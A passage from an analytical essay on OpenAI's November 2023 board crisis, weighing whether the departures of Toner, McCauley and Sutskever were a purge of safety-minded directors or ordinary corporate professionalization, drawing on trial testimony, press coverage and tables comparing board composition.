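He did connect Altman's conduct with safety. At the trial he said it was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. Executives who do not know what has been decided, or who distrust one another, are less likely to notice a dangerous system or agree to stop it. This argument is plausible, but it would justify dismissing almost any chief executive who divides his staff, and it does not depend on any particular view of how fast OpenAI should move.

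Sutskever's doubts also predated some of the episodes in the memo. He testified that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". His doubts therefore began around ChatGPT's launch or earlier, so the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo cannot have started them. He said "planning" was the wrong word for what he had been doing, because there was no prospect of a majority until other directors left the board.

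### Honesty as a condition of oversight

The directors' later testimony is consistent with what they said in 2023. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior". Ortutay and O'Brien quote her as saying the pattern related to Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She added that others at the company were "copying" Altman's dishonesty.

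McCauley explained most clearly how this was connected with safety. She said the nonprofit board's job was to oversee the business beneath it, and its "primary way to do that was being called into question" because the directors could not trust the information they were getting. She thought this was happening just as the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. An ordinary board can rely on other signs that something is wrong, such as falling profits or complaints from shareholders. But this board was supposed to notice if a profitable and popular product was unsafe, which sales figures would not show.

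Some of the evidence supports a milder view of Altman. Murati testified that her concern was about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, 2026). Someone who hates confrontation may well do this without planning to deceive anyone. Altman himself has attributed the criticism to a tendency to avoid conflict, and TechCrunch reports that Sutskever and Murati had complained about his conflict-averse style.

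But this explanation fits the quarrels among executives better than the approvals. Telling two colleagues what each wants to hear is different from telling a board that a safety committee has approved something when it has not. The directors also needed accurate information from Altman, whatever his reasons for not giving it.

The trial did not decide who was right about this. When Altman was asked in cross-examination whether business partners had called him deceptive and a liar, he replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman against Musk. But the jury was ruling on Musk's claim that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity's purpose, and did not have to decide whether the directors had good grounds for firing Altman.

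The directors fired Altman mainly because they did not trust him, and they thought trust was essential because of what OpenAI was building. Nobody has identified a decision about a particular model where he wanted to go ahead and they wanted to stop, which counts against the popular picture of cautious directors trying to halt a reckless chief executive. Safety was still relevant, because a board interested only in growth would have had much less reason to care how many enhancements a safety committee had approved.

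### The quarrel over Toner's paper

The strongest evidence that somebody wanted a director removed because of her views on safety predates Altman's firing. Toner's paper of October 2023 criticized the release of ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. Altman objected and, according to press reports from that November, told her that criticism from one of its own directors could harm OpenAI, which the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time.

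Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. Toner said he did this by lying to other directors, and Transformer notes that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal had already reported something similar. According to TechCrunch, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner removed.

The directors could check this accusation more easily than the others. Almost everything in Sutskever's memo had come through Murati, and establishing the truth about GPT-4 Turbo depended on conversations none of them had heard. But McCauley knew whether she wanted Toner off the board, so the directors only had to compare what Altman had told each of them. This may be why a quarrel over an academic paper did so much damage.

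It is less clear that Altman objected to the paper because it showed concern about safety. Most companies would be unhappy if a serving director published a paper that compared them unfavourably with a competitor, whatever the subject. Sutskever, a safety researcher and another of the three directors supposedly purged for caring about safety, was unhappy too. He called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether the board should ask her to leave, and testified that "at least at one point" he had supported it.

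However, the paper was embarrassing partly because it criticized OpenAI's safety record. A director who can never say publicly that a competitor is being more careful loses one way to put pressure on management. Toner was both a director and a policy researcher whose job was to compare AI companies. Altman could reasonably see a conflict between the two roles, but removing her would have left the board with no one who studied AI policy for a living.

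OpenAI's lawyers could use the paper to suggest a different motive, that the directors favored Anthropic. In the deposition, they asked Sutskever about Toner's former employer, Open Philanthropy, and its links to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. They also asked about the proposed merger with Anthropic. According to early reports, Dario Amodei refused to discuss a merger. But Sutskever recalled a call on the weekend after the firing in which Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He did not know which side had approached the other first. He recalled that Toner was the director who most supported the merger and that he was "very unhappy about it".

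Toner's enthusiasm may reflect which company she trusted, but it is poor evidence that the board fired Altman to bring about a merger. The other three directors needed Sutskever's vote to fire Altman, and he opposed the merger. The two sides also talked only "extremely briefly", and the board had already appointed Murati to run OpenAI as an independent company.

### The empty seats

The directors had also disagreed for months about who should replace Hurd, Zilis and Hoffman. Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that some of them wanted to add a specialist in AI safety, and that Altman and Brockman kept proposing their own candidates in response. Taylor's name had also come up before the crisis, and McCauley testified that she had worried then about how far he would defer to Altman.

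Neither side would give way on filling the three vacancies because the new directors could determine whether Altman could be removed. The four directors who fired him would still have been a majority if one new director had joined, but not if two had. Two new directors loyal to Altman would therefore have been enough to stop the four from firing him, while directors chosen by his critics would have made him easier to remove.

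Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been waiting to act until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures had brought this about. He thought those directors had left for various reasons, so he had not arranged the opportunity. He also had reason to act before the board filled the vacant seats.

Hagey's report suggests that the two sides were arguing partly about safety expertise. But a safety specialist would also have owed Altman nothing, and one of his candidates might have been both well qualified and loyal to him. Each side could sincerely say it wanted a better board while refusing anyone who might vote with the other. Taylor's later appointment as chair therefore looks like a real concession by McCauley, who had doubted him when she could still vote on whether to admit him to the board.

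### Comparing the votes with the departures

If Altman and his allies were punishing the directors who had voted against him, all four should have gone. If they were removing directors for their views on safety, D'Angelo should have stayed, since he ran an internet company and had no background in safety work. If the two sides wanted some continuity between the old board and the new one, one of the four should have stayed, but it could have been any of them.

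| Explanation | Toner | McCauley | Sutskever | D'Angelo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment for the vote | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| Removal for safety views | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Stays |
| Bargain for continuity | Could stay | Could stay | Could stay | Could stay |
| What happened | Left | Left | Left | Stayed |

Punishment for firing Altman doesn't explain why D'Angelo kept his seat. If he was the director who asked Sutskever for screenshots, he played more than a minor part in the firing. But his staying doesn't show that Altman was willing to forgive him, because both sides had to agree to the settlement. Altman may have wanted all four directors gone but been able to remove only three. In that case, D'Angelo's staying is evidence of the old directors' bargaining power and says very little about Altman's motives.

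Removal for safety views fits what happened to all four directors, but the strength of this evidence depends on how surprising the result was. Suppose this explanation made it certain that D'Angelo would be the one to stay, while a bargain for continuity gave each of the four an equal chance of staying. The outcome would then be four times as likely if safety views were the reason, which would be some evidence but far from proof.

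But the directors did not have equal chances of staying. D'Angelo was already negotiating over new directors on the Sunday. Altman had tried to remove Toner only weeks earlier, and she had since told his executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever had signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign. Anyone looking for a member of the old board whom both sides could tolerate would probably have picked D'Angelo without considering safety. If those circumstances gave him, say, a 75 percent chance of staying, the advantage of the safety explanation falls from 4:1 to 4:3, which is almost no advantage.

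Only one of the four directors, D'Angelo, stayed, so anything that set him apart from the other three could explain the result. He was the only one running a sizeable company, he had been doing the negotiating, and he had no career in AI policy or safety research. To separate these explanations, we would need directors who had some of these traits but not others, such as a safety researcher whom Altman found easy to deal with, or a businessman who refused to compromise. D'Angelo has said little in public about the firing, and his vote does not suggest that he cared less about safety than the others. Inferring this from the fact that he stayed would be circular, because it assumes that the others were removed for caring about safety.

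Of the three departures, McCauley's is the least informative. She had no public quarrel with Altman like the one over Toner's paper, and his claim that she wanted Toner out suggests he was not treating her as an enemy in October. By the end of the crisis, she had voted to fire him and held out with Toner after Sutskever gave way. Either could explain why he wanted her gone, whether or not her views on safety also played a part.

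Sutskever's removal doesn't settle whether directors lost their seats over their safety views. He was a safety researcher and by Monday he supported Altman, but that wasn't enough to keep him on the board, which fits the idea that safety views were the problem. But he had also written the memos and voted for the firing, and the letter he signed called for the whole board to resign, including him. Altman had plenty of reasons unrelated to Sutskever's research not to want him back on the board.

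Altman wanted Sutskever to stay at the company, and the two discussed how he could continue his work there. So Altman was evidently willing to employ someone who worried about safety. That fits an innocent explanation, but it also fits a narrower version of the purge reading, in which Altman was happy to employ safety researchers as long as they could not vote to dismiss him. Sutskever never returned to the board, and he left OpenAI in May 2024. He testified that he had "a big new vision" that was better suited to a new company.

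## Why did observers see a defeat for safety governance?

Almost none of the evidence about motives was public in November 2023. Commentators could see that a board with a duty to put the mission before profit had fired its chief executive and failed to keep him out. Many people thought this alone showed that safety governance had failed at OpenAI, and some also concluded that Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their seats for being cautious about AI.

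### What critics wrote at the time

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and a frequent critic of OpenAI, commented on Sunday 19 November, before there was a settlement, when the directors looked likely to give way. He wrote that OpenAI's business existed to serve the nonprofit, yet its employees and investors had quickly gone to work to push out the nonprofit's board. "The tail thus appears to have wagged the dog," he concluded (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI investors’ race to reinstate Sam Altman*). He did not claim to know whether the directors had good grounds for firing Altman, but he was bothered by how easily other people could overpower them, whatever their reasons.

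Marcus was building on an analysis by the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, who called OpenAI's structure "basically a time bomb". OpenAI had relied on Microsoft for most of its money and computing power, and Kahn thought this had in effect given Microsoft control, even though no governance document granted it. If he was right, the directors had lost most of their power years before the crisis revealed the loss.

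The best-known version of this view came from New York Times technology columnist Kevin Roose, in a column that Portside reposted as *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*. Roose described a fight between two visions of AI and concluded, "Team Capitalism won. Team Leviathan lost." The first team sees AI as a powerful new tool, like the steam engine, that will make its owners rich, while the second sees it as closer to an alien life form, a "leviathan" that people must restrain before it kills them.

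Roose saw Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as typical of the academics, futurists and computer scientists who had thought about AI a decade earlier. Many of those people had links to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement regards AI as a threat to human survival. Roose thought cautious people might still join the new board, but that they would lack the old board's veto and be balanced by executives and investors. He said Microsoft and the thousands of businesses that relied on OpenAI's technology would be better off, because they now faced less risk of a sudden upheaval at the company.

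The writer Ed Zitron was much angrier, writing in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* that capitalists had replaced "technological idealists" and that very rich people who disliked the nonprofit's personnel decisions had "defanged" it. But his list of the capitalists includes D'Angelo, who had sat on the old board and voted to fire Altman. D'Angelo had the same job before and after the crisis, so Zitron seems to have sorted the directors by whether they kept their board seats.

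The legal scholar Katharina Pistor found the result less surprising. In Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again*, she wrote that capital usually wins when people disagree about the future of an innovative product, and that the nonprofit had failed to keep its "for-profit offspring on a leash". A 2023 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI’s drama marks a new and scary era in artificial intelligence*, said the future of AI was "firmly in the hands of people focused on speed and profits". WIRED reported in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that the alarm was greatest among people who believed AI could end humanity, because OpenAI's independent directors had been a large part of what set it apart from its competitors.

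### The same reading from the other side

People who wanted AI to develop faster often gave the same account of events but welcomed the outcome. Before the settlement, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue it. (EA is effective altruism, and "decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Armstrong raised the coup only as a possibility. Roberts (2023), who quoted him in a Fortune newsletter, thought the affair would very likely make effective altruism even less popular, whatever had really happened.

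The Daily Beast stated as fact that the firing stemmed from a "reactionary ideology", the belief that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, which it said all the directors behind the firing shared to some degree. Sutskever did have this worry, but it is hard to establish that D'Angelo did. The belief also doesn't distinguish those directors from Altman, who had warned about the same danger, as The Daily Beast acknowledged.

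Zitron wrote that Silicon Valley applauded Altman's return as a "win" for the "good guys". He called it a victory for "effective accelerationists", who want to build technology as fast as possible, and named the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla among the powerful people who had objected to the firing. Zitron disapproved of the celebration, but his account of who won matches what the winners' supporters had been saying about the stakes.

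Altman's own camp helped spread this story. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation reported that his adviser Chris Lehane cast the firing as a coup by effective altruists. It also reported, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that Altman set up a "sort of government-in-exile" at his San Francisco house on the day he lost his job. The coup story was useful to him because people who believed it were more likely to ask how fanatics had got onto the board than whether he had been dishonest.

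Friends and enemies of the old board described its defeat in the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that the description was right, because both relied on the same assumption. They assumed that the firing had been about the pace of AI development, which Toner denied when she resigned, and neither group had seen the evidence on motive. Their agreement does show that insiders and investors were likely to call the next director's vote against Altman an ideological coup, whatever the reason for it.

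### A failed check or a purge

The strong version of the purge interpretation is that Altman and his allies pushed people off the board because of their views on safety. The weaker version is that OpenAI had a check on its chief executive, and it failed the first time anybody used it. The weaker version could be true even if the directors fired Altman for poor reasons and lost their seats through their own clumsiness.

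Marcus argued the weaker version on 19 November, but on the day of the settlement he held neither version and was pleased. He told Colwell, in *‘I was astounded’*, an interview in The Spectator, that Altman had given up his board seat and agreed to an investigation, while D'Angelo, who seemed to Marcus the firmest advocate on the other side, would stay. He expected "more checks and balances" and called the settlement "a very good outcome". In May 2024, after Toner had described Altman's conduct on a podcast, Marcus argued the stronger version, writing that she had been "pushed out for her sin of speaking up", and that McCauley and perhaps Sutskever had been too (Marcus, in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*).

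By then, Toner had publicly accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her removed from the board over her paper. But that attempt failed, and she gave up her seat only in the negotiations after Altman's firing. Marcus conflated the failed attempt with her later exit, and the strong version of the purge claim requires both to have had the same cause.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer widely read in AI, had given a different explanation of that attempt on 22 November 2023. In a comment quoted by Willison (2023), he called the paper a pretext and said that Altman was after a majority. The vote count partly supports him. Without Toner there would have been five directors, so Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote to appoint a replacement. That person could then have helped them choose the next. If Gwern was right, Toner's views on safety mattered less to Altman than her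 vote. But the plan would have needed Sutskever's support, and Altman did not know that Sutskever had wanted for a year to replace him.

The philosopher Toby Ord stated the weaker version most sharply. He wrote that the crisis had "exploded the myth" of Altman's accountability, because it was now clear that the board could not fire him. The New York Times' *The Unsettling Lesson of the OpenAI Mess* began with a similar idea from science fiction, in which the makers of a powerful machine try to turn it off but are too late.

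Rob Bensinger, who works on the risks of advanced AI, thought Ord had drawn too large a lesson. He argued that the crisis showed the staff would not accept the board's decision without good supporting arguments. Nobody knew whether good arguments would have persuaded them, he said, because the directors never gave any. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" made a similar point, that the board has a red button but must explain why pressing it is good for humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected this exchange in his blog post *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, sided with Bensinger. He predicted that if Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo ever fired Altman, they would handle it very differently and get a very different result.

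Bensinger was right that one badly prepared firing cannot show that every firing would fail, but a narrower version of Ord's point still holds. Altman had said earlier in 2023 that people should not trust any one person with AI and that it was important that the board could fire him. After November, he could accurately say only that the board could fire him if it also persuaded the staff and Microsoft, neither of which had a duty to put the mission before its own financial interests.

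### The argument step by step

No single writer set out the whole case, but the published statements add up to an argument like this:

1. The old board existed to put OpenAI's mission before profit.
2. Two of its outside directors, Toner and McCauley, had worked on AI policy or AI risk.
3. Their successors came from business and economic policy.
4. The one attempt to use the board's power against the chief executive cost three of the four directors who made it their seats.
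5. Later directors will therefore be less able or less willing to use that power.

The board's purpose is not in dispute, since the founding papers and the agreements investors signed both stated it. The best reply to critics who mourned the old board is that its directors had seldom acted on that purpose. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* described how OpenAI moved computing resources from its research groups to meet demand for ChatGPT, which strengthened the employees who wanted to commercialize faster. The old board was in charge when this happened.

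Earlier objections had also failed to stop OpenAI's plans. According to The New Yorker, as quoted by thezvi, Holden Karnofsky objected as a director to the capped-profit structure because he thought it badly undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record a vote against it, while the minutes record an abstention, which OpenAI says is correct. The board went ahead anyway. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, had asked Altman above all to protect the Charter's promise that OpenAI would stop competing with another project that came close to AGI and assist it instead. As the first Microsoft deal was closing, he found that it let Microsoft block mergers. He considered most of the Charter "betrayed", but the deal went through.

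The directors exercised little everyday restraint, so the purge reading has to be about a power they held in reserve. That makes Zitron's picture of idealists holding back capital until November 2023 less convincing. It affects the weaker version of the reading less, because a reserve power can influence a chief executive who thinks the board might use it. Altman's months of argument with the other directors over three empty seats suggest that he took that power seriously.

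Toner, whose job was AI policy, fits the description of a safety-minded director. The evidence for McCauley is thinner, and commentators relied a good deal on her ties to effective altruism. A Columbia Journalism Review survey of the coverage at the end of November found that reporters treated Toner's standing in the same movement as part of the explanation for Altman's firing. We can infer from someone's membership of a movement what she probably worries about, but not why she cast a particular vote. This account also leaves out Sutskever, presumably because he ended up on Altman's side, even though he knew more about technical AI safety than either Toner or McCauley.

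The critics described the new directors' backgrounds accurately. Roose called Summers "the Ur-capitalist" and noted that Taylor had led the sale of Twitter to Musk. When the board expanded in March 2024, Mowshowitz looked into Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo and found no sign that any of them had ever expressed a view on AI safety. He saw a move away from people who understood the technology and "away from people concerned about existential risk", meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He thought nobody on the board except perhaps D'Angelo could now test what Altman told them about a model's capabilities or dangers.

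But directors with no record on a subject may still care about it, as Mowshowitz himself pointed out. He argued that most people worry about AI once somebody raises the subject, so directors new to it might come to worry too, although they might also have been chosen because they didn't care. He also didn't think Altman had simply filled the board with friends, since the three newcomers had no known strong ties to Altman and had the standing with outsiders that the old directors lacked. The loss of technical knowledge is the stronger objection, because even a director of good character needs to be able to tell whether a safety claim is true.

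The directors who fired Altman also lost ground in the settlement, although D'Angelo kept his seat and the others got terms for leaving. Emmett Shear, who was chief executive during the final talks, defended the settlement as "the pathway that maximized safety" while doing right by everyone involved (Fortune, 2023). Shear had helped to bring the deal about, so he was unlikely to call it a defeat. But he was comparing it with the alternatives the directors had by then, chiefly a mass move of staff to Microsoft. The settlement could have been the best outcome still available on Tuesday and still be a defeat compared with the directors' position when they fired Altman on Friday.

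It is not obvious what a later director would learn from this loss. The outside directors had no shares in OpenAI, so losing a seat did not cost them a fortune. But their decision to fire Altman was reversed, and their reputations suffered somewhat because much of the technology industry blamed them for nearly destroying the company. A director who watched this might decide never to vote against Altman. Another might decide to write a better press release and talk to Microsoft first. Both lessons are reasonable, but only the first supports the argument's conclusion.

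### Less able, or less willing?

Roose expected any cautious directors on the new board to lack the veto the old directors had, as a minority would. That is a separate matter from the legal powers of the board as a whole, which did not change. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo took over the same nonprofit, with the same right to manage the business and dismiss its chief executive.

Trial documents reportedly indicate that a bare majority of directors could still dismiss Altman until October 2025. If so, dismissing him had even become slightly easier. On the old board, Altman and Brockman held two of the six seats, so all four other directors had to agree. Altman had no seat on the initial board of three, so any two directors could have removed him. On the expanded board of seven he had one vote, and four of the other six directors were enough to remove him.

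| Board | Seats held by Altman and Brockman | Other directors | Votes needed to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old board | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Initial board | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Expanded board | 1 | 6 | 4 |

The old board's main obstacles in firing Altman were the staff and Microsoft, rather than formal votes. The new board faced staff who now knew that a mass threat to resign could work. But well-known directors with experience of large companies would probably find it easier to get both the staff and Microsoft to listen. It is hard to say which effect is larger, but the claim that the new directors were less able to fire Altman looks doubtful.

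The claim about willingness is more persuasive, and it rests more on who became a director than on fear of the old directors' fate. The people choosing the initial board had to find names that Altman would accept and that would calm investors and employees. That process favours people who see a stable, growing company as a success, and is unlikely to select anyone who might one day think the company should not exist. Directors chosen this way would be well placed to carry out a dismissal over safety but less likely to think one was needed. Mowshowitz expected "a bunch of busy business people" to give Altman a free hand from day to day. He thought this misunderstood the board's job, which is to decide whether to fire the chief executive and to choose its own successors.

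By 2026 the weaker version had become almost commonplace. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, but that its new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns and that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination". In April, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asked whether anyone would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Marcus assumed that the board would not stop Altman, and called for review from outside the company. The same month, Mowshowitz dismissed the investigation of the firing as "mostly fake" on his blog, thezvi.

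### What each version predicted

Several of these writers made forecasts. Gwern made the most specific ones, shortly before OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review in March 2024. He expected the review to clear Altman, who might then return to the board, and he expected Murati and Sutskever to lose influence or leave. He also expected the board to add some uncommitted outsiders for show, after which Altman's loyalists would gradually replace other directors until he had a majority that could survive one or two defections. Gwern deserves less credit for the forecast about the review than for the others, since he had already heard that the review was narrow and offered witnesses no confidentiality.

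If Altman's side removed directors for their views, as the strong version holds, it should also have kept other people with those views off the board afterward, even those who were well qualified and friendly to him. Supporters of the strong version did not spell out this implication. Under the weaker version, such a person could join the board and lose the argument whenever safety was expensive.

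| Version | Prediction | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | People known for concern about AI risk stay off the board | Implied by Marcus in 2024 | The appointment of such a person with a full vote |
| Strong | Loyalists gradually replace independent directors | Gwern, quoted by Mowshowitz | Independent directors who stay for years, or who reject Altman's candidates |
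| Strong | Murati and Sutskever lose influence or leave | Gwern, quoted by Mowshowitz | Both keep their roles |
| Weaker | Cautious directors may join but have no veto | Roose, in the column reposted by Portside | A cautious minority that stops or delays a release |
| Weaker | In quiet times the board lets Altman do as he likes | Mowshowitz | Directors who overrule him without a crisis |
| Weaker | The board presses for returns and does not dismiss Altman | Olson, looking back as well as forward | A dismissal, or a costly decision in favour of safety |

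Roose also expected Microsoft to have a larger voice, perhaps with its own board seat. That forecast was mostly wrong, since Microsoft got only a temporary observer. Marcus, by contrast, hoped for more checks and balances, but this was also a prediction. Within days of Altman's return, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* suggested that the new board and the promised investigation could still threaten him.

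Some of these predictions are better tests than others. Altman's survival as chief executive is weak evidence, because a vigilant board with no reason to fire him would also have kept him. Departures are ambiguous too, since people leave companies for many reasons. Whether the directors restrain Altman, and over what, is more informative. A board of loyalists would let him spend and release whatever he liked. If the board resists him over money but never over safety, that fits the weaker version, in which the directors are independent of Altman but no longer put the mission first. The clearest evidence would come from a case where Altman opposed an expensive safety measure and the directors had to decide whether to adopt it.

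## Why did others see ordinary corporate professionalization?

The old board's defenders rarely claimed that it had handled the firing well. Many investors, founders and governance specialists thought that poor handling mattered more than the directors' opinions about AI. In their view, OpenAI had outgrown its first directors and replaced them with experienced ones, as growing companies often do.

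### "Stunningly poor governance"

Daniel Loeb, who runs the investment firm Third Point, said OpenAI had "stunningly poor governance". Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, called the directors "misbehaving children", according to Axios. Neither was neutral, since Loeb held Microsoft shares, which fell nearly 3 percent after the firing, and Altman had once run Y Combinator.

Few people in the industry had heard of some of the directors. The day after the firing, Loeber wrote in *A timeline of the OpenAI board* that people on "Tech Twitter" were asking who on earth McCauley and Toner were. He pieced together the board's history from archived web pages and the nonprofit's filings, and suggested that its many changes of membership should have caused more concern at the time. Unknown directors can be good at the job, but they will find it harder to quickly convince the public that a famous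 chief executive had to go.

At least one investor objected to the directors' supposed beliefs rather than their competence. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had a stake in OpenAI, published an opinion piece headed *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, with a subheading that blamed "misplaced concern about existential risk". His objection fits the purge reading, although he sided against the directors.

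The governance specialists had less at stake, and their criticisms were more precise. MacLellan (2023) interviewed several of them for Fortune during the crisis, in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*. Evan Epstein, who teaches law at UC Law San Francisco, could not believe that the board had fired Altman without telling its own chairman. The four directors had an obvious reason not to tell the chairman, Brockman, who was Altman's closest ally. But an experienced board would probably not have had a chairman who worked for the chief executive. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, criticized the Friday afternoon announcement because it left employees no time to talk the news through. She also thought the directors might have been right to fire Altman but undermined their own goals by doing it badly.

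Other specialists questioned the directors' experience. GUBERNA's *The OpenAI saga*, from the Belgian institute for company directors, asked whether people with technical and academic backgrounds knew enough about finance and corporate governance. This was a little unfair to D'Angelo, who had run Quora for years. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, from the French business school, argued that the board lacked the "corporate heavyweights" it needed to understand Microsoft and manage OpenAI's relationship with it. But it put much of the blame on the founders, who had given a weak board a strange structure and then fallen out with each other. It said the independent directors were "set up to fail" because they had agreed to oversee a simple nonprofit and ended up overseeing one with a business inside it. That explanation cannot apply to Toner, who joined two years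 after OpenAI created the for-profit partnership.

There is also some evidence that the directors were less careless than they looked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *OpenAI facts from a weekend* quoted a news report, based on two people familiar with the board's thinking, that senior leaders had raised concerns about Altman with the directors. The directors therefore had reason to expect the executives' support. The commenter thought this greatly weakened the case that the board was incompetent. It does make the directors' misjudgment easier to understand, although executives who complained privately about Altman might not have been willing to defend his dismissal in front of his staff.

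### What a large company's board normally has

Large companies want enough directors to divide the work among committees, which check the accounts, set executives' pay and find new directors. US stock exchanges require a listed company to have at least three independent directors on its audit committee. OpenAI was private, so the rule did not apply to it. But the old board had only three outside directors, and by that standard all three would have had to sit on every important committee. The initial board had only Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and it appointed Taylor and Summers as a committee to oversee the review of the firing.

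Companies also look for a range of experience. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, lists skills, experience, diversity and independence among the things investors expect. It also notes that boards have moved from mainly overseeing management to helping lead strategy. It described the old OpenAI directors' knowledge as "narrow-but-deep", concentrated on the risks of new technology. This suited a research laboratory but began to look "merely narrow" once ChatGPT had turned OpenAI into a large business.

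Laurie Yoler, an investor who has sat on more than 25 boards, told MacLellan that directors need varied experience to handle problems that come up in every industry. Her examples were large partners, unhappy employees and conflicts of interest, all of which came up at OpenAI within five days.

| What a large company would usually want | Old board | Initial board | Expanded board |
|---|---|---|---|
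| Enough outside directors for several committees | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| A chair who does not work for the chief executive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside directors who have helped run a very large organization | None | Taylor, Summers | Taylor, Summers, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo |
| A lawyer | None | None | Seligman |
| A specialist in finance or economics | None | Summers | Summers |
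| A cybersecurity specialist | None | None | None |
| An AI researcher or AI policy specialist | Sutskever, Toner | None | None |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The expanded board was closer to the normal pattern than the old one in most respects. The table's finance entry is generous, because Summers is an economist, not an accountant. The expanded board did worse than the old one only in AI expertise, which needs its own row for a company that builds AI, though not for most companies.

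### Taylor and Summers

The board that Altman returned to had far more experience with large organizations but less with AI research. In *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*, Goswami and Capoot contrasted the academics and researchers on the old board with the business backgrounds of the new directors.

Taylor was 43, a programmer who had become co-chief executive of Salesforce and chairman of Twitter. When Elon Musk tried to get out of his $44 billion agreement to buy Twitter in 2022, the board held him to it. A Reuters profile of the new directors, carried by TechCentral, credits Taylor with a key role in forcing the purchase through. He therefore had experience of winning a public dispute with a powerful technology executive.

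Summers was Treasury Secretary from 1999 to 2001 and later president of Harvard. He also sat on the boards of the payments company Block and the training company Skillsoft. In April 2023 he had warned that ChatGPT was "coming for the cognitive class" and would replace what doctors do, but this was a worry about jobs, while Toner and Sutskever had mostly been concerned with other dangers.

When he became chair, Taylor promised a "qualified and diverse board" and governance procedures suited to the "importance and complexity" of the mission. He did not say how many directors he wanted (Fortune, 2023).

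### The appointments of March 2024

Three months later OpenAI named three new directors, all of whom had held senior positions in large organizations.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann is a physician who had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she worked on the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. She was then chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, and chief executive of the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. She sat on Pfizer's board and the US president's council of science advisers, and had been a director of Procter & Gamble and Meta. Of the three, she had the experience closest to OpenAI's unusual needs, because she had run a very large charity and had worked in an industry that must test its products for safety before selling them.

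Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony, where she oversaw legal affairs and compliance worldwide, and later president of Sony Entertainment. Before that she was a partner at the law firm Williams & Connolly, where her clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. She was a director of three public companies, including Paramount Global, and held leadership positions at two New York nonprofits.

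Fidji Simo was chief executive and chair of Instacart. According to Singh and Bajwa's *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?*, she had spent a decade at Facebook and ran its main app from 2019 to 2021. Her responsibilities there included the news feed, video and advertising. She had also founded a clinic and research foundation for neuroimmune disorders.

To justify the choices, OpenAI cited the newcomers' experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments" and their backgrounds in technology, nonprofits and board governance. Taylor said they would help the board oversee OpenAI's growth and ensure that it pursued its mission. In November he had promised a board whose experience would include safety. In the March announcement, OpenAI called the appointments a "first step", which left room to add a safety specialist later, but did not describe any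 of the three as one.

The new directors came from a fairly small professional circle. Simo and Taylor both sat on Shopify's board. Simo, Desmond-Hellmann and D'Angelo had all worked for Facebook or sat on its parent company's board. Such connections are common among directors of large technology companies, since boards tend to recruit people their members already know. These connections make it less likely that anyone on the board will find the industry's usual priorities strange.

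### No women, and nobody from AI research

The initial board's critics included two advisers on board appointments, Greg Lau and Patricia Lenkov. MacLellan (2023) quoted them a week after the settlement in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*. They thought the board was too small, too uniform and short of important skills.

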